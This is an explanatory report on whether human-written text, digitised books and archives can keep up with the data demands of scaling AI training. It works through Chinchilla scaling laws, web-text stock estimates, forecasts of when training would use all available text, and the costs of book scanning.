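# Can newly digitised sources and sensors supply enough data to keep scaling AI training?

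## What is training data, and why does scaling call for more of it?

Training data is the material a machine-learning model learns from. For large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, it consists mostly of text that people wrote, such as web pages, books, forum posts and computer code. Developers have improved these models both by making them larger and by training them on more text, and experiments since 2020 indicate that model size and the amount of text have to grow together. Computing power can keep growing as long as somebody pays for chips and electricity, but public text grows only as fast as people write it, so developers have become interested in undigitised archives, video, sensor readings and recordings made specifically for training. Judging whether these sources could fill the gap requires a unit for measuring data and a rule for how much data a given amount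 of computing can use.

### Tokens and prediction

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Common words stay whole and rarer ones are split into pieces. The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts a token of English at about 0.8 of a word, or 4 bytes of plain text. The choice of tokeniser matters little for ordinary prose. Three common ones averaged 621, 645 and 653 tokens a page on the same thousand web pages. It matters more for other material. One of OpenAI's tokenisers fits 4.4 characters into a token of web text but only 2.1 into a token of modern Chinese poetry. Pictures have no natural unit. Image encoders often use hundreds of tokens for one picture, while one estimate of the information in it is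 equivalent to about three tokens of text, so the size of a video archive in tokens depends heavily on how they are counted.

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, a stage in which they are trained to predict the next token. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the answers. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts. It is the average of a penalty for each token, which is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 100% and grows as that probability falls.

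### What a scaling law says

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens:

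L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can foresee every next word. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, which falls as a power of N, and the third is the penalty for limited data, which falls as a power of D. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives a corrected fit to the same runs, in which E is 1.82, A is 482, B is 2,085, α is 0.35 and β is 0.37. Each doubling of the data therefore removes about 22% of the remaining data penalty, so the gains shrink but never reach zero.

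Two DeepMind models illustrate this. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, its limited size added about 0.05 to its loss and its limited data added about 0.13. Making Gopher larger without more data could therefore have lowered its loss by at most 0.05. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on the same computing budget, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Its two penalties are nearly equal by the same formula, at about 0.08 each. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

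### From compute to data

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. For each token, running the model forward takes two FLOP per parameter, and calculating the adjustments to the parameters takes about four. Total compute is therefore C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model trains on fewer tokens. To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes on each of nine compute budgets. On every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had too little data. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best number of tokens both rose roughly as the square root of compute, at a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training at that ratio is called compute-optimal.

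This differed from the usual practice at the time. An influential 2020 study from OpenAI had advised that developers with ten times the compute should make their model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to that study's use of a single learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they needed to. Data became a serious constraint on scaling only with the 2022 result.

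The rule that links data to compute follows in two lines. If D = 20N, then N = D/20, and putting that into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20. Solving for D:

D = √(20C/6)

Multiplying a training budget in FLOP by 20, dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives the compute-optimal number of training tokens. For Chinchilla's budget of about 5.8e23 FLOP (58 followed by 22 zeros), the result is 1.4 trillion tokens, which is the number it was trained on. For 5e28 FLOP, a scale that often comes up in forecasts, the result is about 400 trillion tokens, in a model of some 20 trillion parameters.

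The data needed for training grows with the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute requires 10 times the data, and 4 times the compute requires twice the data. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and that runs of 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. If both estimates hold, the data needed would double every year and pass 800 trillion tokens by 2030.

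### Why developers train on more than the optimum

"Optimal" here means the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. It leaves out the compute needed to use the model afterwards, which is about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token. A company that expects heavy use does better to train a smaller model on more data than the rule prescribes, which is called overtraining. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) considers a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data gives the same quality and cuts total compute by 28%. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that the case for overtraining small models is even stronger when developers draw many answers to one question, as they now often do, and both the compute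 and the benefit of the extra attempts are counted.

The published figures in the table show how much practice has changed. The first three rows come from Hoffmann and colleagues, the Llama 3 8B ratio from the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and the other ratios from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*.

| Model | Year | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
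|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
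| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters on any one token. Counting all their parameters would lower the ratios to 22 and 16, so some of the apparent rise comes from a change in how models are built. Still, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that among models whose parameters anyone can download, the ratio of data to active parameters grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and that recent ones use about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The three Llama 3 models suggest that developers overtrain their largest models least, because overtraining those costs the most. It is hard to tell how far this holds for the biggest commercial systems, since their makers mostly don't publish the numbers.

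Replacing the 20 in the formula with the ratio actually in use shows how demand for data changes. Villalobos and colleagues think fivefold overtraining, or 100 tokens per parameter, is a reasonable guess for future frontier models. That multiplies the data needed by √5, about 2.2, so a run of 5e28 FLOP needs 900 trillion tokens. At the same ratio, a developer with 400 trillion tokens would use them all in a run of 1e28 FLOP, a fifth of the compute.

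A developer short of data can also train a larger model than is compute-optimal for the data available. In a simple calculation with data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could give the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute-optimal scaling before progress stops, but would require 100 to 1,000 times more compute.

### Does the 20-to-1 rule still hold?

The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter dates from 2022 and was based on the text and model designs of that year. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways, but the formula they fitted in the third implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting software had stopped too early, and their corrected fit gives about 20, in line with the other two methods. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that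 the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%. They refitted the law under all three possible readings and got about 20 each time.

The optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters can vary with the data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured an optimum of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two newer collections of filtered web text. Forecasts of data demand change less than the ratio does, because the number of tokens needed for a given amount of compute grows with the square root of the ratio. At 5e28 FLOP, a ratio of 10 calls for 290 trillion tokens, while a ratio of 20 calls for about 400 trillion.

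The best ratio of data to model size may change as compute grows. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that it stays fixed, finding that model size and data both grow as the square root of compute in two sets of training runs, the original Chinchilla runs and a later set called Farseer. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, read the Farseer runs differently. They object that the standard formula treats size and data as independent, when each helps more if the other is plentiful. With that interaction included, the best ratio falls as compute rises on the Farseer runs but rises on their own runs. If the Farseer trend continued to 5e28 FLOP, the data requirement would be about a third of what a fixed ratio implies; if the trend in their own runs continued, it would be roughly double. Nobody has training runs large enough to settle this, so the 400 trillion figure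 is best taken as an order of magnitude.

How much those tokens would improve a model is even less certain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for scaling laws that matched each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit did. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, these laws' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. A run of 5e28 FLOP would use almost 90,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla did.

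### What counts as more data

A library may have a stock of a million books and a flow of twenty thousand new ones a year. Training doesn't use text up, so the next model can learn from the same stock, but that model is expected to be larger and to need more data. If demand doubles every year, then once it equals the stock, each year's flow has to match everything people had accumulated before.

Only part of a stock of data is useful for training, but a model can learn more from that part by training on it again. Similarly, a student may own thirty textbooks, find only ten useful, and learn something more by rereading those ten. The raw stock is all thirty books, and the effective stock is the ten useful ones plus whatever the rereading added. Villalobos and colleagues make the same two corrections to the stock of web text. They keep only 10% to 40% of what remains after duplicates are removed,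 then add an allowance for training on the same text more than once.

The difference between volume and novelty is harder to quantify. A camera that films an empty car park for a year produces a lot of data, but almost every frame is easy to predict from the one before. A token that a model already predicts with near certainty barely changes the model during training, so such footage would use compute and teach it very little. Novelty also depends on the model, since the first hour might be useful to one whose training data had included no car parks. The scaling law has no term for novelty. Its D counts tokens from one mixture of text, and Hoffmann and colleagues never completed a full pass through their dataset, so their runs repeated no data. The 400 trillion tokens in the worked example are therefore unrepeated tokens, about as informative as the text in those experiments.

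The supply of data from any new source, whether scanned books or the output of a billion cameras, must grow as fast as the demand that rising compute creates. A model must also be able to learn something from the data that it could not already predict.

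## How much text is there, and when would training use it all?

In the best-known estimate, from 2024, Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected a single training run to use all of it around 2028. Both figures come from a chain of rough estimates, several of which could be off by a factor of two or more. Such errors change the estimated date much less than the estimated stock.

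### Counting the web

No complete list of web pages exists, so Villalobos and colleagues used the nearest thing, a search engine's index. They estimated the size of Google's index from word counts, using a method other researchers published in 2016. If a word appears on one in every thousand pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Across 100 words, ranging from common to rare, the median estimate was 250 billion pages, but the estimates varied widely between words, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

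The next step is the amount of text on a page. Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages from which most open training datasets come, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text on its average page. At 4 bytes a token, the calculation is:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues ran a simulation that drew each input from a range, instead of multiplying the central values. Their median is probably higher because their range for bytes per token, 2 to 5, extends further below 4 than above it, and fewer bytes per token means more tokens. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages, whose range spans a factor of 12.

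Two choices in the method strongly affect the estimate of the web's size. Villalobos and colleagues used Google's interface for programmers, which shows about twice as many results for a given word as its ordinary search page. Using the search page would have roughly halved the estimate. The method also assumes that Common Crawl is a fair sample of the web's languages. About 45% of its pages are in English, but according to one survey, only 20% of the web is. If the survey is right, the web could be up to 2.25 times larger than estimated.

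Common Crawl contains more than 250 billion page copies, but only 75 billion distinct addresses. The same arithmetic gives about 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl, a quarter of the estimate for the indexed web.

A second method starts from the number of internet users instead of the number of web pages. Villalobos and colleagues used statistics published by large platforms to estimate that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They assumed that the average user writes the same amount every year, scaled the 2024 estimate by the number of users in each year, and added up the results. The total is 3,100 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 1,900 trillion to 5,200 trillion. It includes text that search engines cannot reach, such as posts on closed platforms, so it is an upper bound for the indexed web.

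That interval is narrower than the one for the indexed web, but the inputs are weaker. For example, Villalobos and colleagues made four estimates of the text on closed platforms, each by scaling up from one site according to its share of web traffic. The estimate based on Reddit was 140 trillion tokens, and the one based on Facebook was 3,000 trillion. They also made an error in their figure for Meta's messaging apps, converting an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens when, at 0.8 words per token, it should be about 7. Correcting this would raise the apps' estimated yearly output from 165 trillion tokens to about 260 trillion.

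| Stock of text | Central estimate (tokens) | Range (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |
| Effective stock of public text | 300 trillion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

The first three ranges are 95% intervals and the last is a 90% interval.

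### How much of it is worth training on?

Many web pages are spam, near-copies of other pages or lists of products, and training on them does little for a model. Villalobos and colleagues based their correction for quality mainly on two experiments from 2023. In the first, researchers built a dataset called RefinedWeb by removing duplicates from Common Crawl and filtering out about 30% of the text. The resulting 5 trillion tokens produced better models than curated collections of books, papers and other sources. In the second, researchers used ordinary filters to reduce Common Crawl to a fifth of its size, then ranked the remaining text by how well a language model could predict it and discarded half. Models trained on the remaining tenth of Common Crawl did best, and putting the discarded text back brought no apparent benefit.

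Based on these results, Villalobos and colleagues keep 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text. That range is a judgement, and a fairly strict one, since the RefinedWeb result alone would support keeping 70%. The share worth keeping also depends on how scarce text is, because a developer with plenty can keep only the best tenth but may prefer mediocre text to none when supplies run short.

The middle of the range is about 20%, which leaves roughly 100 trillion tokens of the indexed web. The second correction is for repetition. Experiments suggested that training on the same text several times can be as useful as having 3 to 15 times more data. Villalobos and colleagues capped this multiplier at 5 because higher values would require a very wasteful number of passes. Multiplying 100 trillion by 3 to 5 gives 300 to 500 trillion. Their headline figure of 300 trillion is at the bottom of that range,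 and the paper estimates that the stock will be about 400 trillion by the time training uses it all.

The two corrections nearly cancel out, so the effective stock is about the same size as the raw stock. But only about a third of the effective stock is distinct text, and the rest is the estimated benefit of training on that text repeatedly. A developer would therefore finish a first pass through all the usable text well before using up the effective stock.

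### Why the web grows slowly and training sets grew fast

Villalobos and colleagues assume that the stock of web text grows by between 0% and 10% a year. The evidence on its growth is contradictory. Measured by the word-count method, Google's index rose and fell for about a decade without clear growth. Over a similar period, the number of internet users rose by about 2% a year, the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%, and the amount of text on an average web page by 2% to 4%.

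The index may have stayed steady because pages disappear about as fast as people create them. Studies of broken links find that between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, so people could be adding around 10% more pages each year without the index growing. Google may also limit the size of its index, dropping the least useful pages when better ones appear. In that case, the index is a poor measure of the web's growth. Internet traffic grew much faster, by 24% in 2016, but most of it comes from people reading and watching, so it gives only an upper bound on that growth.

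The second method gives a rough check. If people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024 and the total stock was 3,100 trillion, the whole web was growing by 6% to 16% a year. That is a little faster than the indexed web in the model, but still slow compared with the growth in demand.

The supply of text grows slowly because it depends on how much people write. The number of tweets per user stayed roughly constant for years, which suggests that the volume of text mostly follows the number of users, and more than 60% of the world's population is already online. Hiring writers would not speed up growth much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, or nearly 90 trillion tokens, and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The amount of AI-generated text can grow much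 faster, but the estimate excludes it.

Training sets grew fiftyfold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Llama 3 in 2024. They could grow this quickly because they started out tiny compared with the web, and most of the extra text was already online. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, Villalobos and colleagues found that dataset size grew 2.4-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.0). Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, gives a slightly higher rate of 2.7.

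### The forecast

The simplest version of the forecast assumes a constant growth rate. The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. If they grew 2.4-fold a year, they would reach 24 trillion in 2025, 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028, which is about the size of the effective stock. They would pass 100 trillion tokens, roughly all the distinct text worth using, in 2027. After that they could grow only by repeating text or filtering it less strictly.

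Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection. They took a forecast of the compute used in each year's largest training run and converted it to tokens with the compute-optimal rule. The two projections agree until about 2030, after which the second slows because chips, electricity and money limit compute growth. Giving the two equal weight, the researchers estimated that training would use the whole stock in 2028 in the median case, with an 80% chance of a date between 2026 and 2032. The run that used it all would take about 5e28 FLOP.

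This forecast assumes compute-optimal training. Fivefold overtraining would bring the date forward to 2027. With hundredfold overtraining, developers would have used the entire stock by 2025. Villalobos and colleagues found that hundredfold overtraining could be profitable under some assumptions about customer demand.

### How much time does a larger stock buy?

Suppose that demand for training data grows by a factor g every year and has just reached the size of the stock. If the stock were k times as large, demand would need to grow by another factor of k to use it up. That takes t years, where g^t = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

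t = ln(k) / ln(g)

With g = 2.4, tripling the stock delays the crossing by ln(3)/ln(2.4), or about 1.3 years. A hundredfold increase delays it by only 5.3 years. The table shows how the answer depends on the growth of demand. The compute-optimal rule implies a factor of 2.0 if compute grows fourfold a year, Villalobos and colleagues found a historical trend of 2.4, and *AI in 2030* gives a rate of 2.7.

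| Size of the new stock | Demand grows 2.0× a year | 2.4× a year | 2.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as large | 1.0 years | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |
| 3 times as large | 1.6 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 10 times as large | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 100 times as large | 6.6 years | 5.3 years | 4.6 years |

The formula shows why the range of dates is fairly narrow even though the stock is so uncertain, and why growth of the web hardly affects it. The 90% interval for the effective stock runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, but at the historical growth rate, training datasets would grow from the lower value to the upper one in only 2.6 years. If the web grew by 20% a year instead of 10%, after a decade it would be 2.4 times larger than at the slower rate, enough for one more year of growth in training datasets.

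Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding all the text on closed platforms and in private messages would delay the point at which training uses all the available text by only about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use most of this extra text, because of privacy concerns and because competing companies control it. The formula also counts every added token as equally useful as the existing ones, which favours new sources.

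The delay depends much more on how fast demand grows. If training sets grew only 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold larger stock would delay the shortage by 11 years instead of five. So whether text runs short depends at least as much on how developers train their models as on how much text they can find.

### How have the forecasts done?

Villalobos and colleagues have published two forecasts. The first, from 2022, predicted that training would use up all high-quality text by 2024. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens of such text because they assumed that it is a roughly even mix of web pages and curated material, such as books and scientific papers, and curated material is scarce.

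Training sets reached 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so the forecast of demand was about right, but the estimate of supply was much too low. Llama 3's training set alone was 50% larger than the estimated supply. The 2024 version raised the estimate fivefold because of the finding that well-filtered web text can beat curated collections, and by another factor of two to five because of the benefit of repeated passes. The estimate rose from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. By the delay formula, a thirtyfold increase in supply delays the date by 3.9 years, which matches the forecast's shift from 2024 to 2028.

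The revision has the same main title as the original, so a citation of the paper could refer to either estimate. The 10 trillion figure covers a narrow class of high-quality text used once in training, while the 300 trillion figure covers filtered text from the whole indexed web, increased to allow for several passes. Anyone who compares a training set with the smaller figure will conclude that text ran out years ago.

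It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast, but developers have disclosed some figures. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, used hardly more tokens than Llama 3 a year earlier. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 the same year, and Meta reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. The trend line reaches 24 trillion in 2025 if it starts from 10 trillion in 2024, or 36 trillion if it starts from Llama 3's 15 trillion. The largest disclosed training sets were therefore keeping up with the forecast, but the Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout totals include more than ordinary web text. Alibaba added text extracted from PDFs and text generated by its own models, and Meta counted images and video.

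The most informative disclosure for 2026 is that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 1e26 FLOP. Some of these were among the best in the world when they came out. Anthropic disclosed this when Kaplan (2026) published the pre-training losses of Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure covers all of training, including the stages after pre-training.

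The compute-optimal rule gives about 18 trillion tokens for a 1e26 FLOP training run, or 6% of the effective stock. Overtraining raises that to 41 trillion at 100 tokens per parameter, and to about 90 trillion at the 484 used for Kimi K2. Even 90 trillion is less than a third of the effective stock, though it is close to the 100 trillion tokens of distinct text. The trend line for 2026 gives 58 trillion, so most of Anthropic's models probably use fewer unless they are heavily overtrained.

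"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and the forecast depends on the largest models. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov argues that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's biggest models having used more than 1e26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that the company's next large pre-training run, planned for January 2027, will take about 1.5e27 FLOP, and that around 60 tokens per parameter is optimal for models of this kind. These guesses imply about 120 trillion tokens, a little below the trend line's 138 trillion for 2027. They are one outsider's estimates, but they show how a company's largest model could be close to the forecast even if most of the models it releases are modest.

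Other developers may need more compute and data than Anthropic for similar results. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The disclosure does make 2028 look early for a developer like Anthropic. A run of 5e28 FLOP is 500 times the size of a 1e26 FLOP run. If compute per run grew fourfold a year from the end of 2026, runs would reach that size in about four and a half years, in 2031. With fivefold overtraining, a run of about 1e28 FLOP would use up the stock, and runs would reach that size in 2030. Both dates are within the forecast's range but later than its median.

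Demand for text might never reach the supply if developers stop increasing the size of their training runs. Kaplan argues that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, he even considers it possible that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in a single run. Demand for text would then level off far below the supply. The 2024 forecast allowed for slower growth in compute, but not for the possibility that progress hardly depends on compute.

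### Has training already reached "peak data"?

Some prominent people believe that AI training has already run short of data. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that AI had reached "peak data", because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. A month later Elon Musk said that AI companies had used up practically all of human knowledge for training during 2024. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had thought this unlikely in 2023, when he gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would stop AI from scaling.

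Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* cites Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) for the view that high-quality human text could run out between 2026 and 2032. That range matches the 80% interval from Villalobos and colleagues, so it probably repeats their forecast and isn't independent evidence.

Musk's claim is too strong on any of the estimates above. The largest disclosed training sets of 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, which is 3% of the indexed web and about 15% of the part worth training on. These sets leave out nearly everything people have written in private or never put online.

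The claim holds up much better if it is limited to developers who relied on Common Crawl, the free web archive, because developers other than Google cannot download Google's index. Common Crawl has 130 trillion tokens, and keeping 10% to 40% of them leaves 13 to 52 trillion. The training sets of 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and 36 to 40 trillion in 2025 fall within that range, so these developers may well have been close to exhausting good web text when Sutskever and Musk spoke. To get more, they would have to crawl pages that the archive lacks, at a time when more websites are blocking crawlers, or gain access to private text.

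Training doesn't use up text the way we use up oil, but Sutskever's point about a "peak" still holds because it is about relative growth. The stock of text grows by at most 10% a year, so it cannot keep up for long with training sets that more than double each year.

If pre-training had depended on a supply of text that ran out in 2024, losses should have stopped falling soon afterwards. The losses that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2026 show that they did stop for a while. According to 机器之心, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly equal losses. The plateau may have had nothing to do with data, since developers were improving their models through later stages of training, which can raise abilities without changing the pre-training loss.

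Then the losses began to fall quickly. Anthropic's fell from 0.279 to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2, while an unreleased model from November reached 0.225. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

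These figures do not measure how much text the newer models used. Larger models, better filtering, generated text and improved algorithms can all reduce the loss without new human writing. OpenAI's test also consists entirely of code, so part of the improvement may come from training on more or better code. 机器之心 notes that METR found no comparable acceleration in a broader index of abilities. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-training had stopped improving models by the end of 2024.

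*AI in 2030* takes a position between these two. It expects that frontier training runs could use all public human text before 2030, but that data in general will not run out by then, because developers can turn to images, video and generated data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It lists a data shortage among the things that could slow AI progress before 2030, but also notes that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training. Those techniques need far less human text. *AI in 2030* estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, started from only tens of millions of tokens of human-written text, from which the model generated trillions more.

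## How much text can still be digitised or unlocked?

The estimates so far cover text that is already online. A great deal of writing is also on paper, in private accounts and on company servers, and developers have begun to buy some of it. Printed books are the easiest part to estimate, because libraries have catalogued them. In 2010 Google merged many catalogues and counted about 130 million distinct books. At 100,000 tokens a book, they would hold 13 trillion tokens.

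That length, about 80,000 words, is typical of a novel, but books in real collections are longer on average. Books3, a collection of pirated e-books, averages about 141,000 tokens a book, based on figures from Villalobos and colleagues. The volumes that Google scanned at Harvard average about 247,000, partly because they include bound periodicals. At these three lengths, the world's books would total 13, 18 and 32 trillion tokens respectively.

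Books would therefore add 13% to 32% to the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text on the indexed web. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, this would postpone a shortage by two to four months, according to the delay formula. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes every book is new to the model and good enough to train on.

Books matter more to a developer who relies on Common Crawl. If a fifth of Common Crawl's text passes the filters, about 26 trillion tokens are usable, and the 18 trillion from books would let training datasets keep growing for about seven more months. The books total also exceeds the 2022 forecast's estimate of 10 trillion tokens for all high-quality text.

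Some of this text is already digital. Google said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million books, which would hold 4 to 10 trillion tokens. Other developers cannot simply download them, because many are still in copyright and only Google and its partner libraries have the files. HathiTrust, an archive that research libraries share, has about 18 million volumes, but most are copies of the same Google scans.

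### What does a scanned library yield?

In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) turned scans of Harvard's library books into a published dataset of 983,004 volumes and 242 billion tokens, equal in size to 1.6% of Llama 3's training set. They started from a list of 1,075,899 volumes in a project that Google and Harvard began in 2006. About 71,000 had no scanned pages, and the team held back roughly 21,000 more, mostly because it could not establish that they were out of copyright.

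Scanning produces pictures of pages, which software converts to text by optical character recognition (OCR). Google's quality score for the Harvard text, which is not an error rate, averages 88 out of 100 and varies a lot between volumes. OCR handles most ordinary prose well, but it scrambles tables, graphs and sheet music and leaves page numbers and running heads in the middle of sentences. Cargnelutti and colleagues trained a small classifier to sort 18 billion lines of text, and it labelled 13% of them as noise or broken text. The classifier was right only 71% of the time in tests, so the 13% is a rough estimate.

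Cleaning the text took little compute. A single Apple chip processed 860,000 volumes in about five days. Only 3.8% of the volumes were near-copies of others in the collection. Web filters discard most of the text they process, so a token from a library is much more likely to be worth keeping than one from a web crawl.

At least 60% of the Harvard volumes date from 1820 to 1920, so they contain little modern science and no recent events. But the collection also includes at least a million tokens in each of 230 languages, and a few million can help considerably with a language that has little text online. More than 629,000 volumes are over 100,000 tokens long, while the average web page has fewer than 2,000, so books are a good source for training models to follow long documents.

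### Newspapers and archives

Newspapers and archives are harder to estimate, partly because archives often measure their holdings in metres of shelf. Harvard's scans average about 630 tokens a page. The US National Archives has more than 10 billion pages of paper records, which would hold over 6 trillion tokens at that rate. Archives worldwide could plausibly hold more text than all printed books.

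Archive pages would yield much less useful text than book pages, because many are forms, ledgers or handwritten letters, with fewer words and more recognition errors. Archivists also can't cut up a unique document to feed it through a fast scanner. The US National Archives set a goal of digitising 500 million pages by 2026. Meeting that goal would have covered about 5% of the collection and yielded some 0.3 trillion tokens.

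A newspaper page holds several times as much text as a book page. If each newspaper page holds 5,000 tokens, 100 million pages hold half a trillion tokens. But OCR software often confuses columns, headlines and advertisements, and newspapers print many of the same agency reports. Cargnelutti and colleagues are preparing a newspaper dataset with the Boston Public Library, which should give a better idea of how much text is usable after accounting for OCR errors and duplicates.

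### Buying books to cut them up

AI companies have concentrated on books. The fullest public account of how they obtain these books is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from a lawsuit three authors brought against Anthropic. The company began with pirated copies, downloading the 196,640 books in Books3 in early 2021, at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen that June, and at least two million from PiLiMi, another pirate library, in July 2022.

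Seven million books of Books3's average length would hold about 1 trillion tokens. The number of distinct titles was probably much smaller. Six books by the plaintiffs appeared 22 times in these collections. Well-known books may have more copies than most, but the example shows how much a count of files can overstate the amount of new text.

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let those conversations lapse and bought printed books in bulk, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Within about a year the company had spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books, according to the Washington Post article excerpted in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and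 Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026).

Those totals suggest a cost of around $10 a book, though it could easily be several times more or less. At 141,000 tokens a book, that is about $70 per million tokens. Buying and scanning all 130 million titles would cost about $1.3 billion, which a large AI company could afford. Finding the books would be harder, because many titles survive only in libraries. At a few million books a year, the work would take decades.

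Anthropic wanted books for their good prose and well-organised facts, and does not seem to have bought them simply because it was short of tokens. Futurism's *Low Quality Internet Speak* reports that one co-founder hoped books would teach the models "how to write well". Anthropic trained two models on different subsets of the scanned print books, each only a fraction of the total, and tested whether more, fewer or different books gave better results. If it had been desperate for volume, it would presumably have used them all.

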